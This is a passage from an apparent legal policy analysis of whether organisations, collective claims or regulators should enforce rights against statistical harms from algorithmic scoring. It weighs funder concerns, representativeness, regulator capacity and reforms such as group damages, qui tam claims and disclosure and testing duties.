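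Beske's argument is about who should decide, and does not try to show that more private lawsuits would be good policy. Beske acknowledges critics who say that such lawsuits give too much power to unelected judges without specialist knowledge. Beske also defends people who sue over their own rights, so the argument is of little help to a researcher or charity with no right of its own at stake. The constitutional objection carries less weight in the EU and the UK, because legislation there can give an organisation standing without an injury.

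### Whether lawyers and funders would gain most

Some of the American scholars whom Beske cites worry, as British business groups do, that collective claims do more for lawyers than for the public. They argue that multiplying a fixed payment across a class can produce enormous liability, and that companies may pay the lawyers to drop the case. In Mary Louis's case, only about half of the maximum that SafeRent agreed to pay was for class members.

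Leiser makes a related argument about the GDPR in *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation*. The paper's publisher, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, is a think tank within the law firm Hunton. Its funders include the firm and more than 85 member companies, which have an interest in facing fewer claims.

Leiser accepts that collective claims are essential for harms spread too thinly for individuals to pursue, but he worries that the claims can lose their connection with demonstrable harm. A company may win before a regulator and then face a collective claim over similar conduct. AI tools also make it cheaper to find possible breaches and draft complaints. He suggests clearer rules on what counts as damage, more openness about funding, and better coordination between regulators and courts.

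He also suggests that courts should admit collective claims only if they are "anchored in demonstrable harm". Whether statistical harm would meet this test depends on whose harm a court considers. If each of the 700 rejected applicants for the training scheme had to prove that they lost a place, none could do so from the selection rates alone. If evidence about the whole group were enough, the 200 lost places would meet the test.

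Concern about funders is a weak reason to oppose wider standing for injunctions, because an injunction produces no money for a funder to share. The concern is stronger for damages claims, but courts can address it. The Amsterdam court, for example, made SOMI show that its funders did not control its case against X.

### Whether organisations speak for the people affected

An organisation can win a case and still neglect some of the people it claims to help. For example, campaigners persuaded the CJEU that governments may not make phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. The court still allows targeted retention, such as keeping the records of people in a particular area. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou argue that this protects the majority but leaves people in disadvantaged areas exposed to surveillance.

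A union challenging the training scheme could face a similar conflict. Correcting the score would help future applicants from group B but hurt some from group A, and the union may have members in both groups. The union might also accept a promise to change the score even if the 700 people already rejected would prefer compensation.

The Dutch Supreme Court requires an organisation suing on behalf of a group to show that a large enough part of the group supports it. This requirement makes most sense when the judgment will bind people who never joined the case. It is harder to justify when the organisation only wants a court to stop an unlawful practice, since nobody gives up a claim for money. But a badly prepared case can still set a precedent that hinders later ones. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center's suit against CoreLogic set one that other housing groups must now overcome.

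### Whether regulators would do it better

Regulators can demand records, can sue without having been injured themselves, and answer to the public through elected governments. But government bodies were the plaintiffs in only 21 of the 342 opinions that Yu and colleagues analysed. Nine of those were consumer protection cases. In some of the nine, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, accused firms of misrepresenting what their AI could do. The count understates what regulators do, because many of their cases settle, as those against Rite Aid and Earnest did.

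Enforcement also changes with the government. The EEOC stopped pursuing complaints based only on disparate impact in 2025, although Congress had not changed the law. Research that Beske cites found that Congress is more likely to encourage private lawsuits when the other party controls the executive branch. Private standing can provide a backup when a regulator does not act.

Regulators that are willing to act can also fail. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, but Pi and colleagues report that the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

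One compromise would let an organisation sue only after a regulator has had a fixed time to act, much as American workers can normally go to court 180 days after complaining to the EEOC. This would reduce the overlap that Leiser criticises, but urgent cases would need an exception. Offlimits obtained its order against Grok's sexual deepfakes in about a month, and a six-month wait would have left the victims unprotected.

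### What the main reforms would change

The simplest reform is to let suitable organisations seek injunctions without a mandate where the law doesn't yet allow it. If the UK adopted Article 80(2) of the GDPR, a charity or union active in data protection could challenge unlawful scoring in the training scheme without recruiting any of the applicants. The employer would have to change its system but would pay no compensation, so other employers might see little reason to check their own systems before someone sues.

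This reform would also not help a claim that is weak for other reasons. If the Connecticut centre had been able to sue CoreLogic, it would probably still have lost, as Carmen Arroyo did, because the landlord had chosen the screening criteria and made the decision.

Group damages would give companies a stronger reason to check. In the training scheme, a court could order the employer to pay for all 200 lost places and then decide how to divide the money. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal can already make this kind of award in competition cases. Elsewhere, legislators would have to change the law on damages as well as standing. In the US, they would also face the federal courts' rule that every class member needs standing to receive individual damages.

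Total damages can become very large. If all six million people in the Bulgarian case had received €510, the tax agency would have owed about €3 billion. Basing the award on an estimate of the group's actual loss would avoid totals unrelated to the harm. This approach would work better for lost training places, which have a market value, than for distress.

A third option is to give public interest organisations standing by statute, as the District of Columbia has done for consumer cases. Other US legislatures could do the same for housing and employment cases, provided they said clearly that the organisations need not show an injury. Beske finds that courts in a growing number of states, including Florida and Indiana, are adopting standing tests similar to the federal one.

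Congress cannot remove the injury requirement in federal court, but Jonathan Siegel, whose work Beske cites, has proposed a way around *TransUnion*. Congress would convert the fixed payments in existing statutes into *qui tam* claims, which people bring on the government's behalf. People with false terrorist alerts in their TransUnion files might then be able to sue even if the alerts never left the company, provided the courts accept that such claims are constitutional.

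It is uncertain how many organisations would use a new right to sue. Non-profits and the other small categories of plaintiff account for only ten of the 342 opinions that Yu and colleagues analysed. Strict standing rules may explain part of this, but so may a lack of money. The German federation's case against Meta lasted 13 years, and few charities could afford to litigate for that long. Without funding, a new right might mainly help groups that already litigate.

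Disclosure duties would instead give claimants more information. If each decision had come with a notice, Suzanne Kisting-Leung would have known whether Cigna had used PxDx to refuse her claim, and Workday's applicants would know which employers had switched on the AI features. But one person's notice cannot reveal a gap between groups. To reveal such gaps, companies would have to publish results by group or give them to a regulator or union.

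A legal duty to test systems and report the results would also make claimants rely less on a company's private tests, which lawyers may be able to keep confidential, as Workday's did. For statistical harm, such a duty would probably achieve more than wider standing alone, because the right to sue is of little use to people who have no sign that anything is wrong.

The effect of wider standing on oversight would depend on the duty that people could sue to enforce. Yu and colleagues observe that plaintiffs already tend to sue over how a company collected data or described its product, because those claims are easier to prove than a harmful outcome. If the law required only a notice, people might sue over missing notices, and companies might learn to send them without changing the score. An employer that had to publish its selection rates would find it harder to comply without revealing the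 gap between groups.
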